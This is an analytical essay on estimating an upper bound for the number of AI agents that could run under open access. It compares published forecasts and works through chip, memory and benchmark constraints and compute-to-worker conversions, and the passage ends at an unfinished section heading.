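# Forecasting the largest number of AI agents that could be deployed under open access

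## What is counted, and what open access and an upper bound mean

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with limited human direction. Because an agent is software, anyone who has one can start another within seconds, as long as there is hardware to run it. Several groups have tried to estimate how many agents there could be, some because they study jobs or the pace of AI research, others because they worry about the moral claims of very large numbers of digital minds. One version of the question is how many agents people and organisations could deploy at most if anyone able to pay the running cost could deploy as many as they liked.

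*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the number of systems matters. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so a hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the workforce. If each copy were so expensive that only a few could run, almost nothing would change at first.

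Published figures for the number of AI agents differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates about 7 million on the hardware OpenAI had in 2025. A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), also for Epoch AI, estimated that tens to hundreds of millions of agents could run on the most capable models and about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. *Agent Adoption* (2025), from the market-research firm IDC, forecasts more than 1 billion agents in active use by 2029. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) quotes the investor and engineer Rohit Krishnan, who reasons that eight billion people using agents in earnest would soon mean a trillion agents, or 125 each. *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues,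 2025) repeats a forecast of 2 to 5 trillion by 2036. Some of this spread reflects uncertainty about chips and customers, but much of it arises because the sources count different things.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Running a trained model to produce tokens is called inference, and it happens on AI chips, which are processors built for that kind of arithmetic. One chip can serve many streams of tokens at once, so counting chips doesn't give the number of agents. That number depends on how a single agent is defined.

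### Units of counting

The unit closest to the hardware is the concurrent session, one agent running at a given moment. Li and Bye use this unit, defining an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Engineers can directly measure how many sessions a system can run at once. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that NVIDIA describes, does this by replaying recorded coding sessions, including their reasoning and tool use, while requiring the system to meet set targets for how soon the first token arrives and how fast the rest follow. The same chip can usually run more agents if each one runs more slowly, so a count of concurrent sessions needs to specify their speed.

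Anyone interested in companionship or moral status will want to count persistent individuals instead, such as one virtual assistant per user. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) considers several quantities, including the amount of computation, the scale of welfare and the influence on society, but mainly counts individuals, distinguished by their relationships with people. If one model on one cluster of chips holds conversations for a hundred virtual friends, they count as a hundred individuals, even though most would be idle at any given moment. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week.

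IDC counts software products that somebody has set up and put to use. The billion agents it expects in 2029 include agents inside larger applications, standalone agents, agents that customers configure with little or no code, and bespoke ones. They would carry out 217 billion actions and consume 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day, or only about 3,700 tokens/calls per agent. A session producing ten tokens a second would generate that many in about six minutes. Epoch AI put the output of OpenAI's models alone at roughly 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, five times what IDC expects from all the world's agents in 2029. Either IDC's agents are idle nearly all the time, or its "tokens/calls" are not the tokens that model developers charge for. In *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, a set of IDC slides, Perilli (2026) repeats the totals and expects custom-configured and standalone agents to dominate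 in future. A customer can configure an agent and then hardly run it, so the number of these agents can grow a lot without much new hardware.

User counts are the easiest figures to find, but they are a poor guide to the number of agents, because they count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who runs several agents all day. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 people at the 99th percentile of daily users inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day across parallel agents. That is equivalent to more than two and a half agents per user running around the clock.

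The last kind of count, worker equivalents, expresses the output or running time of AI as a number of human workers. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million is one example, and it depends largely on the conversion method. The same computing power yields about 100,000 workers by one method and 80 million by another. A simpler method converts by hours alone. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so one nonstop session supplies the hours of 4.2 employees, and Li and Bye's 1.9 billion sessions become 8 billion full-time workers. This method doesn't account for how fast or how well the agents work.

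The table converts one billion of each unit into the average number of concurrent sessions over the week. Peaks would be higher because people in the same part of the world tend to be awake at the same time.

| One billion of these | Assumed activity | Average concurrent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Users like the heaviest at OpenAI | 60 hours of agent work a day each | 2.5 billion |
| Nonstop sessions | 168 hours a week | 1 billion |
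| Full-time workers, by hours | 40 hours a week | 240 million |
| Virtual friends, after Shiller | 6 hours a week | 36 million |
| IDC's active agents | 3,700 tokens a day, at ten a second | 4 million |

### Two papers with mismatched units

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate the economies of China and the United States with agents as a factor of production. When agents can produce on their own, total output in the model is

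Y = φ_H N^α [(1 − ω)R]^(1−α) + φ_A A^α [ωR(1 + δs)]^(1−α)

The first term is the output of N human workers, and the second is the output of A agents. R is the capital stock, ω is the share of it that goes to AI, and s is the level of AI capability. The remaining symbols are coefficients. A is the machine equivalent of N, so it should count things that do work.

Qian and Liu base the starting number of agents on numbers of users. For China, they multiply 230 million users of generative AI by 65%, the share in a survey who said that their organisations regularly used it, which gives 149.5 million agents. For the United States, they multiply 159 million employed people by the 28% of employees who had used generative AI at work, which gives 44.5 million. They base the growth rate on public reports that China gains more than 10 million agents a year. That figure is about 85 times the number of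 new apps in Apple's App Store, and it looks like a count of products. Qian and Liu reduce it to 5 million because not every new agent becomes a productive one. Later, to argue that China's growth could accelerate, they use yearly installations of industrial robots as a proxy because, as they correctly note, no standard international metric for software agents exists. However, their method adds a yearly number of new products to a number of users, so the total does not count any one kind of thing.

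The mismatch affects the results because, with α near 0.59, a tenfold increase in A multiplies the agents' part of output by about 3.9 if nothing else in the model changes. The growth rate also looks odd. Adding five million to 149.5 million in a year is growth of 3.3%, whereas IDC expects the number of agents as it defines them to grow 40-fold between 2025 and 2029.

Refai-Ahmed and colleagues, who work mainly in the chip and telecommunications industries, want to know when networks will run short of capacity. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots, digital assistants, and inference engines embedded in devices and microservices, the small programs from which engineers build large online systems. Few of these would pursue a task over many steps. The researchers assume 25 billion connected devices in 2026, growing by 5% a year, and multiply by an average number of agents per device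 that rises from 2 to 100 over the decade. That gives 50 billion agents in 2026 and about 4 trillion in 2036. IDC's figures imply about 25 million active agents in 2025, so the two sources' starting estimates already differ by a factor of about 2,000.

Nearly all the growth comes from the multiplier, and the evidence for the multiplier is thin. To support their figures in the trillions, Refai-Ahmed and colleagues cite a mobile-network report from Ericsson, a 2023 report on connected devices, an academic review of how firms implement AI, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. None of these is an obvious source for a count of agents. The paper also has two curves that level off at 5 trillion. It sets this limit "to represent systemic capacity" and does not derive it from chips, power or money. The curve that never levels off is called the "upper bound scenario", but it reaches only 4 trillion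 by 2036, which is below the limit on the other two.

### Open access

Open access means that anyone who pays the running cost may deploy any number of agents, with no caps, waiting lists, licences or vetting. A real service can meet some of these conditions but not others.

Price limits access because a developer who charges several times the running cost (chips, electricity and upkeep) shuts out some customers without refusing anybody. Caps, such as a limit on sessions per account, barely affect ordinary users but restrict the few who would run thousands of agents and who matter most to the maximum. Vetting limits who can use a service at all, through identity checks, licences or lists of approved customers. Location matters because a service may be sold in one country and unavailable in another, because of the law or the company's own choice.

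While a developer keeps a model's weights (the learned parameters needed to run it) private, every authorised copy runs on hardware that the developer or its partners operate, and they can set all the other terms of access. Once people can download the weights, caps and vetting lose most of their effect, and the relevant hardware becomes every suitable chip that anyone can buy or rent. People who download the weights still need chips to deploy any agents.

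Published estimates seldom include any of this information. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million covers one company's inference hardware. Li and Bye's figures cover all the hardware that manufacturers could build with the projected supply of memory, and their summary gives no access condition. Reading those figures as counts of deployed agents means assuming that the whole stock is free to run agents for anyone who wants them. IDC forecasts adoption, so its figures already reflect whatever prices and restrictions its analysts expect. These estimates therefore differ in their access conditions as well as in the quantities they measure.

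### Upper bounds

An upper bound is a number that the true count should not exceed if the stated assumptions hold. Forecasts more often give a median or a high percentile. The forecaster thinks the true count is equally likely to be above or below the median. Shiller's demand-side estimate for 2030 has a median of about 5 million digital minds and a 97.5th percentile of about 2.3 billion. According to the model, there is still a 2.5% chance that the number will be higher than 2.3 billion.

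Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes Epoch AI's new estimate as nearly 2 billion agents "at the upper bound", assuming they run on cheap models. That label can mislead, because Li and Bye base the figure on their central assumption about hardware. More chips, or a model cheaper to run than the one they chose, would raise it. The figure is the highest among the scenarios they present, but the true number could exceed it without contradicting their method.

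If an upper bound is calculated as a product, every factor has to be set at its own upper limit. If the number of agents is the number of chips times the agents per chip, the forecaster needs the most chips that manufacturers could deliver and the most agents that a chip could carry. A middling value for either gives a scenario instead of a bound. Using the limits makes the bound loose, because overestimates multiply. Three factors that are each ten times too high give a total a thousand times too high. High percentiles compound in a similar way. If three independent factors each take their 97.5th-percentile value, the chance that all three turn out so high is one in 64,000, and the product lies far beyond the 97.5th percentile of the total.

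An upper bound can be true but too high to be useful. A quadrillion agents is almost certainly a correct upper bound for 2030, but knowing it wouldn't change any planner's decisions. A bound is useful when it rules out a number that somebody believes or is preparing for.

An upper bound also applies only to the unit it counts. Suppose that hardware limits the world to 2 billion concurrent sessions. With perfect scheduling, those sessions could run 56 billion virtual friends, each active for six hours a week. Hardware hardly limits the number of configured agents that almost never run, so a trillion of them is conceivable. That would be a count of stored settings, with little bearing on how much work AI is doing.

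### Supply and demand

Two separate things limit deployment. The supply ceiling, S, is the number of agents that the available hardware could run at once. The demand ceiling, D, is the number that people and organisations would deploy at a given price, p, if supply were unlimited. The number actually deployed, N, cannot exceed the smaller of the two:

N ≤ min(S, D(p))

Either ceiling is a valid bound by itself, so a forecaster who trusts only one can still use it. Comparing the two shows which one limits deployment. If hardware could run 2 billion agents and customers wanted 300 million, doubling chip production would not change the number of agents, but lower prices or better reliability might raise it greatly. The comparison works only if both ceilings refer to the same date and unit. In practice, this means converting individuals or users into concurrent sessions using utilisation, the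 share of time a deployed agent is running.

Under open access there are no waiting lists, so if customers want more agents than the chips can run, the rent on chips rises until enough customers drop out. The running cost that anyone may pay therefore depends partly on demand. Demand is not limited to one agent per person, since a user can run several in parallel and an agent can start others. It stops growing when one more agent is no longer worth its cost to whoever is paying. Li and Bye work out the supply and leave open whether demand will keep up. Shiller estimates both supply and demand, and expects interest, comfort and felt need to limit the number of digital minds before computing power does.

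## Estimating how many agents the available chips could run

The supply ceiling, S, is the product of three quantities:

S = C × f × a

C is the number of chips, f is the share of them that runs agents, and a is the number of agents that one chip can run at once. Li and Bye estimate S for the chips that manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Project shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the processor in an AI chip.
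2. Work out how many NVIDIA GB300 chips that memory could equip. This gives C in GB300-equivalents, a unit that expresses mixed hardware as a number of chips of one type.
3. Multiply by the number of concurrent agents that one GB300-equivalent can run.
4. State what share of the hardware runs agents. Li and Bye count all of it, so f is 1. They use a lower share, 20%, only when they estimate revenue.

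The number depends heavily on the model. Stewart estimates 30 to 170 million concurrent agents for the most capable models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million. The figure of 1.9 billion is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

### From memory to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists three parts whose supply limits AI chip production: advanced logic wafers, which become the processors; CoWoS, a packaging method that joins processor and memory; and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC dominates the first two, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. All three parts have been scarce since 2023. Every chip needs all three, so a forecaster could start from any of them. The scarcest gives the lowest limit, and Li and Bye take that to be memory. Starting from memory also means the forecaster doesn't have to guess how NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon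 and Huawei will divide the market, because their AI chips all use HBM.

According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 GB300s holds 20.7 terabytes of HBM, or about 288 gigabytes per chip. A million terabytes would therefore be enough for about 3.5 million GB300s.

Even past shipments have to be partly estimated. NVIDIA reports sales of its H100 and H200 chips together, although the H200 has 76% more memory. Epoch AI models the switch from the H100 to the H200 by fitting an S-shaped curve to six public data points, then simulates the uncertainty. To estimate components used from chips sold, it also adjusts for manufacturing lags, growing inventories and chips that export controls left unsold. A projection to the end of 2027 has all these uncertainties, plus those of forecasting.

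Li and Bye's summary doesn't state how many chips lie behind the 1.9 billion agents, but a published benchmark result allows a rough reconstruction. On the AgentPerf benchmark, one GB300 can run 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li and Bye used that figure, or one close to it, then

C ≈ 1.9 billion ÷ 57.5 ≈ 33 million GB300-equivalents,

which would carry about 9.5 million terabytes of HBM.

We can check this number against sales data. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold about 1.5 million GB300s and 1.9 million of the slightly weaker GB200s, and Epoch AI estimates that together they make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. If we treat the two chips as equal, the world's total stock was equivalent to about 8.5 million of them. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a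 year since 2024. If the stock grew at the same rate, about 5 million of the 8.5 million were sold in 2025. If that growth continues, another 13 million would be sold in 2026 and 32 million in 2027, for a total of about 50 million.

The reconstructed figure of 33 million is two-thirds of the trend-line figure. I would expect it to be lower, because it is projected from the supply of a scarce component and the trend line ignores that scarcity. This crude check suggests that 33 million is about the right size.

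### What fixes the number of agents per chip

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which mainly takes arithmetic. For an agent, the prompt includes its instructions, the files it has opened and the record of what it has done so far. In the second, decoding, the chip generates the output one token at a time. This mainly takes memory traffic, because for every new token the chip must read the model's weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier text.

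Epoch AI works through both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. The weights fill 500 gigabytes, and an ideal rack reads them in 0.87 milliseconds. The rack can use a single reading to produce one token for each of several hundred users, so engineers group users into batches. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a batch of B users takes about

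t = max(1.5 B, 869 + 0.5 B) milliseconds.

The first term is the arithmetic and the second is the memory traffic. The two can overlap, so the slower one sets the time. Going from 200 users to 800 quadruples the output of a batch, but the batch takes only 31% longer. Above about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, so total output stops rising and each additional user slows down all the others. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, that limit is reached at only 130 users.

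A rack can serve more users past that point if they accept slower service. Epoch AI sets the minimum speed at 35 tokens per second, close to what several commercial services delivered when it checked. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports measurements from Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to NVIDIA's GB300 system. With five simultaneous requests, each user received 160.9 tokens per second. With 1,536 requests, about 300 times as many, the speed fell to 31.9 tokens per second, about a fifth of the original, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

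Memory sets a separate limit, because each session's KV cache has to fit in the HBM left over after the weights are loaded. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token of context, which comes to 0.28 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000.

Agents also spend time waiting, for example while a test suite runs or a web page loads. A waiting agent needs no new tokens, so the chip can serve someone else, but its cache still has to go somewhere. The operator can leave it in HBM, move it to slower memory, or delete it and repeat the prefill later. A simple formula combines these factors:

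a = min( T / (v g), M / m )

T is the chip's total output in tokens per second, v is the required speed while an agent is writing, and g is the share of time it spends writing. M is the free memory per chip, and m is the memory one session's cache uses. If agents wait on tools half the time, g is 0.5 and the first limit doubles. The second limit doesn't change unless the operator stores idle caches elsewhere.

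The next table applies the formula to Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, with g set to 1. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. Dividing each total by the number of chips and by 35 tokens per second gives the limit from speed. The limit from memory uses the GB300's memory capacity.

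| Prompt length | Limit from speed (agents per chip) | Limit from memory (agents per chip) | Agents on 33 million chips, by the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 165 | 1,000 | 5.4 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 50 | 320 | 1.6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.1 | 63 | 140 million |

Varying the context length alone changes the estimated number of agents by a factor of 40. Epoch AI uses 25,000 tokens because that is about the average prompt length in agentic coding, though long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

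Epoch AI compared its theoretical model of token output with 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share the same architecture, and adjusted three parameters to fit. In the adjusted model, chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The model also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. This technique raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

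The bottom row of the table is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a fresh prompt that needs a full prefill, but an agent's prompt consists mostly of text that the model has already processed at earlier steps. If the cache from the last step is still available, the chip only has to process the new text. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, on which agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion. Much of the agents' total was text that the model had already processed. If the cache is reused well, the number of 128,000-token sessions per chip would be between 4 and 63, and memory would matter more than arithmetic.

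### AgentPerf

AgentPerf directly measures the number of agents per chip. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, it replays recorded coding sessions with contexts of varying length and keeps every simulated agent active for the whole test phase. This constant activity matches Li and Bye's nonstop sessions. NVIDIA reports results at target speeds of 20 and 60 tokens per second per agent.

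Wccftech, a hardware news site, reproduces the figures that NVIDIA published for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| | GB300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Concurrent agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |

A 41-fold gap per chip is surprisingly large for chips one generation apart. NVIDIA attributes the GB300's advantage to the fast links that let all 72 chips in a rack work as one system. Linking more chips leaves a larger share of their memory free, because each linked group needs its own copy of the model's weights. Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights would take up 2.4% of the memory in a GB300 rack, but about 44% in a server with eight H200s. The H200s would therefore have much less room for the caches of individual sessions, and so for large batches.

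Part of the gap may come from tuning. Artificial Analysis runs and verifies configurations that vendors submit for their own systems, and NVIDIA submitted the one for the GB300. Otherwise, Artificial Analysis builds its own, as it seems to have done for the H200. It also reports that configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro had been improving almost daily since the model's release. The 57.5 is therefore a well-tuned result at one moment, and an ordinary operator might get less from the same chip at first and more a few months later.

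The figure is close to the 50 agents per chip that Epoch AI's model implies for 25,000-token prompts. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the two numbers are for different AI models and Epoch's model ignores cache reuse. Still, two separate methods give about 50 agents per GB300 for a large open model doing ordinary coding work.

At 61,400 agents per megawatt, 1.9 billion agents would draw about 31 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. The true requirement is higher if the benchmark's power figure excludes cooling and other overhead.

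### AgentX

The research firm SemiAnalysis has a second benchmark, AgentX, in its InferenceX test suite. The older InferenceX tests used single requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and Epoch AI calibrated its model on such results. SemiAnalysis argues that real agent traffic is quite different, with sessions that have many turns and long contexts, reuse most of their earlier text, call tools constantly, and sometimes start many subagents at once. The firm spent more than $3 million building a dataset to reproduce this traffic, and it runs the tests continuously on more than 1,000 chips of many types.

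The data come from users of Claude Code who agreed to share their sessions. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the published traces leave out the prompts, the code and the tool output, but keep the length of each request, the amount of reused text, the branching into subagents and the timing. Replaying a trace puts nearly the same load on a chip as the original session did. But these volunteers may not be typical Claude Code users, and an agent that books travel or answers customers could have much shorter contexts.

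AgentX produces curves of total output against speed per user, not a single number of agents per chip, and the published results mostly compare one system with another. For example, doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how the company used its optimisation system, Maxwell, to rewrite the software that runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller DeepSeek model, on NVIDIA's B200 chips. The rewritten software's peak output on AgentX was three times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. With more than a hundred concurrent sessions, each user also got answers twice as fast. doubleAI is advertising its own product, but a threefold gain on unchanged hardware is large enough to matter for any forecast. SemiAnalysis counts more than 50 improvements targeting AgentX that its partners have contributed to open-source serving software.

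This evidence does not justify multiplying 57.5 by three, because NVIDIA had already tuned its AgentPerf configuration, while doubleAI used standard software as its baseline. Still, a value of *a* measured in mid-2026 will probably be out of date by the end of 2027.

### Why top models run so many fewer agents

Dividing Stewart's ranges by 33 million chips gives one or two agents per chip for Claude Fable 5 and about five for the lightest of the frontier models. By these estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro runs 30 to 60 times as many agents as Fable 5 on the same hardware.

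These figures for top models rest on weaker evidence than the figure for DeepSeek. Anyone can load an open model onto a rack and measure it, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the size or design of their best models, so outsiders have to infer the running cost from indirect evidence such as price. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose price per output token was 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI earned a gross margin of 50% while Kimi's developer sold close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run. If OpenAI's margin were 75%, the ratio would be less than two. The frontier estimate's range of 30 to 170 million partly reflects real differences between models, but some of it must come from uncertainty about how much hardware each session occupies.

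### Growth in inference capacity

Recent data suggest that the capacity to run agents is growing faster than computing power. Forecasters often assume that the two grow at the same rate when they extend an estimate to later years, which would make their estimates too low. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines an index of chip performance with data on chip sales and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

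This is because arithmetic is often not the bottleneck. The index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer hardware has improved in all three. As the comparison with the H200 shows, a chip with more memory and better links can run many more agents than you would expect from its arithmetic speed alone. The index scores are in GB300-equivalents, like the October estimate, but the two conversions may differ because the index compares how well chips perform, while the October estimate starts from how much memory manufacturers ship.

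In May, Epoch AI had projected slower growth. It expected the output of a fixed model to rise 3.4-fold a year, in line with the chips' arithmetic capacity. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so it expected arithmetic capacity to be the limit in the long run. One year of faster growth doesn't refute a long-run projection, and much of the gain may have come from a single generation change, when racks of 72 linked chips replaced servers of eight. But over two years, growth of 3.4-fold a year multiplies capacity by 12, while growth of 4.6-fold a year multiplies it by 21.

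### Which assumptions raise the estimate and which lower it

Li and Bye count chips when the memory for them ships, and acknowledge that data-centre construction and other constraints could delay when the hardware comes online. If shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, nearly 40% of the chips from 2025 to 2027 ship in the last six months of 2027. An average delay of six months would therefore reduce the number of agents that could run on DeepSeek V4 Pro at the end of 2027 from 1.9 billion to about 1.2 billion.

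Counting all the hardware also assumes that nobody uses any of it for other work, such as training models, running experiments, generating videos or ranking social media posts. In practice, developers use a great deal of hardware for training, and Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If agents got 20% of the chips, the share that Li and Bye use for revenue, the total would be 380 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro or 6 to 34 million on top models. Setting f to 1 is still reasonable for an upper bound, because the owners could in principle switch all their chips to running agents.

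The calculation also leaves out everything an agent needs besides AI chips. An agent's tools run on ordinary processors with ordinary memory, and operators who move idle caches out of HBM need more of that memory. Downing reports that ordinary memory is already in short supply and that demand from agents could worsen the shortage.

Other assumptions also make the estimate too low to serve as an upper bound. It leaves out chips built before 2025, many of which are still running, though this matters little if the H200 is typical of them, at 1.4 agents each. It also assumes GB300 performance for every chip, which matters more because some of the memory shipped in 2027 will go into newer designs. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's own measurements, in which Vera Rubin delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on agentic coding. Such a maximum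 usually comes from the operating point where the older system does worst, and this one is measured per unit of power, not memory. But if half the memory went into newer chips that ran only three times as many agents per gigabyte, the total would still double.

Models are also starting to need less memory. Ferreira (2026), in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs a quarter of the HBM, though it hallucinates more than its proprietary competitors. Where memory is the limit, using a quarter as much per session allows four times as many sessions. The 50 million chips from the sales trend would then run 11.5 billion agents, six times Li and Bye's highest figure, without any improvement in chips or software.

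Chips without HBM can also run agents. Small models can run on gaming cards, laptops and phones, none of which are covered by a projection of HBM. As the model shrinks, the hardware limit on the number of agents rises until it no longer rules anything out. Setting an upper bound therefore requires specifying the weakest model that would still count as an agent, for example by requiring it to complete a particular set of tasks, and then finding the model that passes and needs the least hardware to run.

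## Other ways to get from computing power to copies or equivalent workers

Benchmarks that count agents per chip are recent and cover only a few models. Forecasters have more often divided the hardware's computing power by the amount needed to run one copy of a model or to match one human worker. There are four main ways to do this, and two of them give answers about 70 times apart for the hardware OpenAI had in 2025, so a worker count is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

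These calculations measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Most of the sources count hardware in H100-equivalents, named after the NVIDIA chip that was standard in 2024. A chip of the GB200 and GB300 generation counts as about 2.5 H100s, based on its speed at 16-bit arithmetic.

### Reusing the hardware that trained the model

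When a training run ends, the developer could use the same chips to run copies of the new model. To calculate how many copies the chips could run, let P be the number of parameters in the model, D the number of training tokens, T the length of the run in seconds, and s the speed of each copy in tokens per second.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token, a standard rule that appears in Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. Generating a token takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter, because the model doesn't have to work out how to change its weights. So

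speed of the training cluster = 6PD / T

speed that one copy needs = 2Ps

copies = (6PD / T) ÷ (2Ps) = 3D / (T × s)

The size of the model cancels out, because a model ten times as large needs ten times as much hardware both to train on the same text in the same time and to run each copy.

OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. SemiAnalysis estimated that year that the company used about 13 trillion tokens and 90 to 100 days. For the speed of a copy, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggested ten words a second as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. That is about 13 tokens. With a 90-day run,

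copies = 3 × 13 trillion ÷ (7.8 million × 13) ≈ 390,000.

Davidson's own estimate for GPT-4 was 300,000 copies. He started from a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP lasting 115 days, guessed that the model had 500 billion parameters, and rounded the speed to ten tokens a second. His inputs imply 10 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 302,000 copies. He then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which gave him 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. In the formula, all of this growth comes from the data. The hundredfold increase in data from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would mean training on 1,000 trillion tokens, and developers would probably have to generate much of that text with other models.

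Model size cancels out only if the forecaster knows the number of training tokens. If the forecaster knows only the total training compute, the result depends on model size again. This affected the estimate in the 2024 LessWrong post that compared a hundred million AGIs with the American workforce. The post used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training compute and 1.76 trillion parameters for its size, which gave 52,000 copies. But GPT-4 probably uses only about a tenth of its parameters for any one token, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 518,000.

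Holden Karnofsky had made a related argument in 2022, that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. His version assumes that running the copies uses the same total compute as training did, so the result doesn't depend on T, and the copies get 3D/s seconds of running time in total. GPT-4's training compute would have been enough for only about 95,000 copy-years. Reaching Karnofsky's range requires a training run that is much larger relative to the compute needed to run a copy. For example, a run of 10^30 FLOP, nearly 50,000 times GPT-4's, would be enough for about 320 million copy-years if each copy used 10^14 FLOP a second. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reasoned similarly in 2024 when he predicted that by about 2027 the hardware that trained a model could run millions of instances of it.

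All these versions assume that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it. They are usually less efficient at running it, because training keeps every chip busy with large batches, while users send requests at irregular times. Dean assumes that chips reach 35% of their rated speed during pretraining and 10% when serving users whose requests are hard to group. With those values, the estimate of 390,000 copies of GPT-4 falls to 110,000.

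The formula also fits current models less well than it fits GPT-4. Developers now use much of their training compute for post-training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. 6PD understates this compute because it leaves out what the model uses to generate the attempts. Dean expected post-training to take 60% of a leading company's training compute in 2026 and at least 90% in 2027. For such models, a forecaster needs the total training compute and the model's size, and leading developers publish neither.

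The larger problem with using the training-hardware method for an upper bound under open access is that it counts only the cluster that trained the model. That cluster belongs to one company and is only part of the hardware the company uses. Dean estimates that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training in 2024. The method therefore gives a rough estimate of how many copies could appear soon after a model is finished, but the true maximum could be far higher.

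### Dividing by the human brain

The oldest of the four methods divides computing power by an estimate of what a human brain does:

workers = C / B

C is the hardware's speed in FLOP per second, and B is the number of FLOP per second that would match a brain. Most forecasters take B from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, who thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's inference hardware performed about 10^25 FLOP a day in 2025, or 1.2 × 10^20 a second. Dividing by 10^15 gives about 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

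Nobody knows B to within a factor of ten, because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, the exact timing of a neuron's signals can matter, and the signals are noisy. Shiller also points out that much of the brain keeps the body running and processes movement and the senses, and that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. Counting only the parts needed for thinking might reduce B to 10^14 or 10^13, which would raise OpenAI's total to between 1 million and 12 million.

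Knowing B exactly would still leave open how much computing power an AI model needs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce a token. At 13 tokens a second, that is 1.3 to 7.8 trillion FLOP a second, or 130 to 770 times less than the brain estimate. The same hardware could therefore run 15 to 89 million streams of GPT-5. If B is right, either GPT-5 does much less than a brain, or it does some things with far less computation. Both are probably true, since GPT-5 can't do many ordinary jobs but can translate a page in seconds.

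The brain method is of little use for counting agents that people can already deploy, but it is more useful for hypothetical systems. If human-level minds don't resemble today's language models, no one can yet measure how much computing power each one needs. The brain is then one of the few reference points for estimating how many such minds the world's chips could support.

### Dividing tokens produced by tokens per worker

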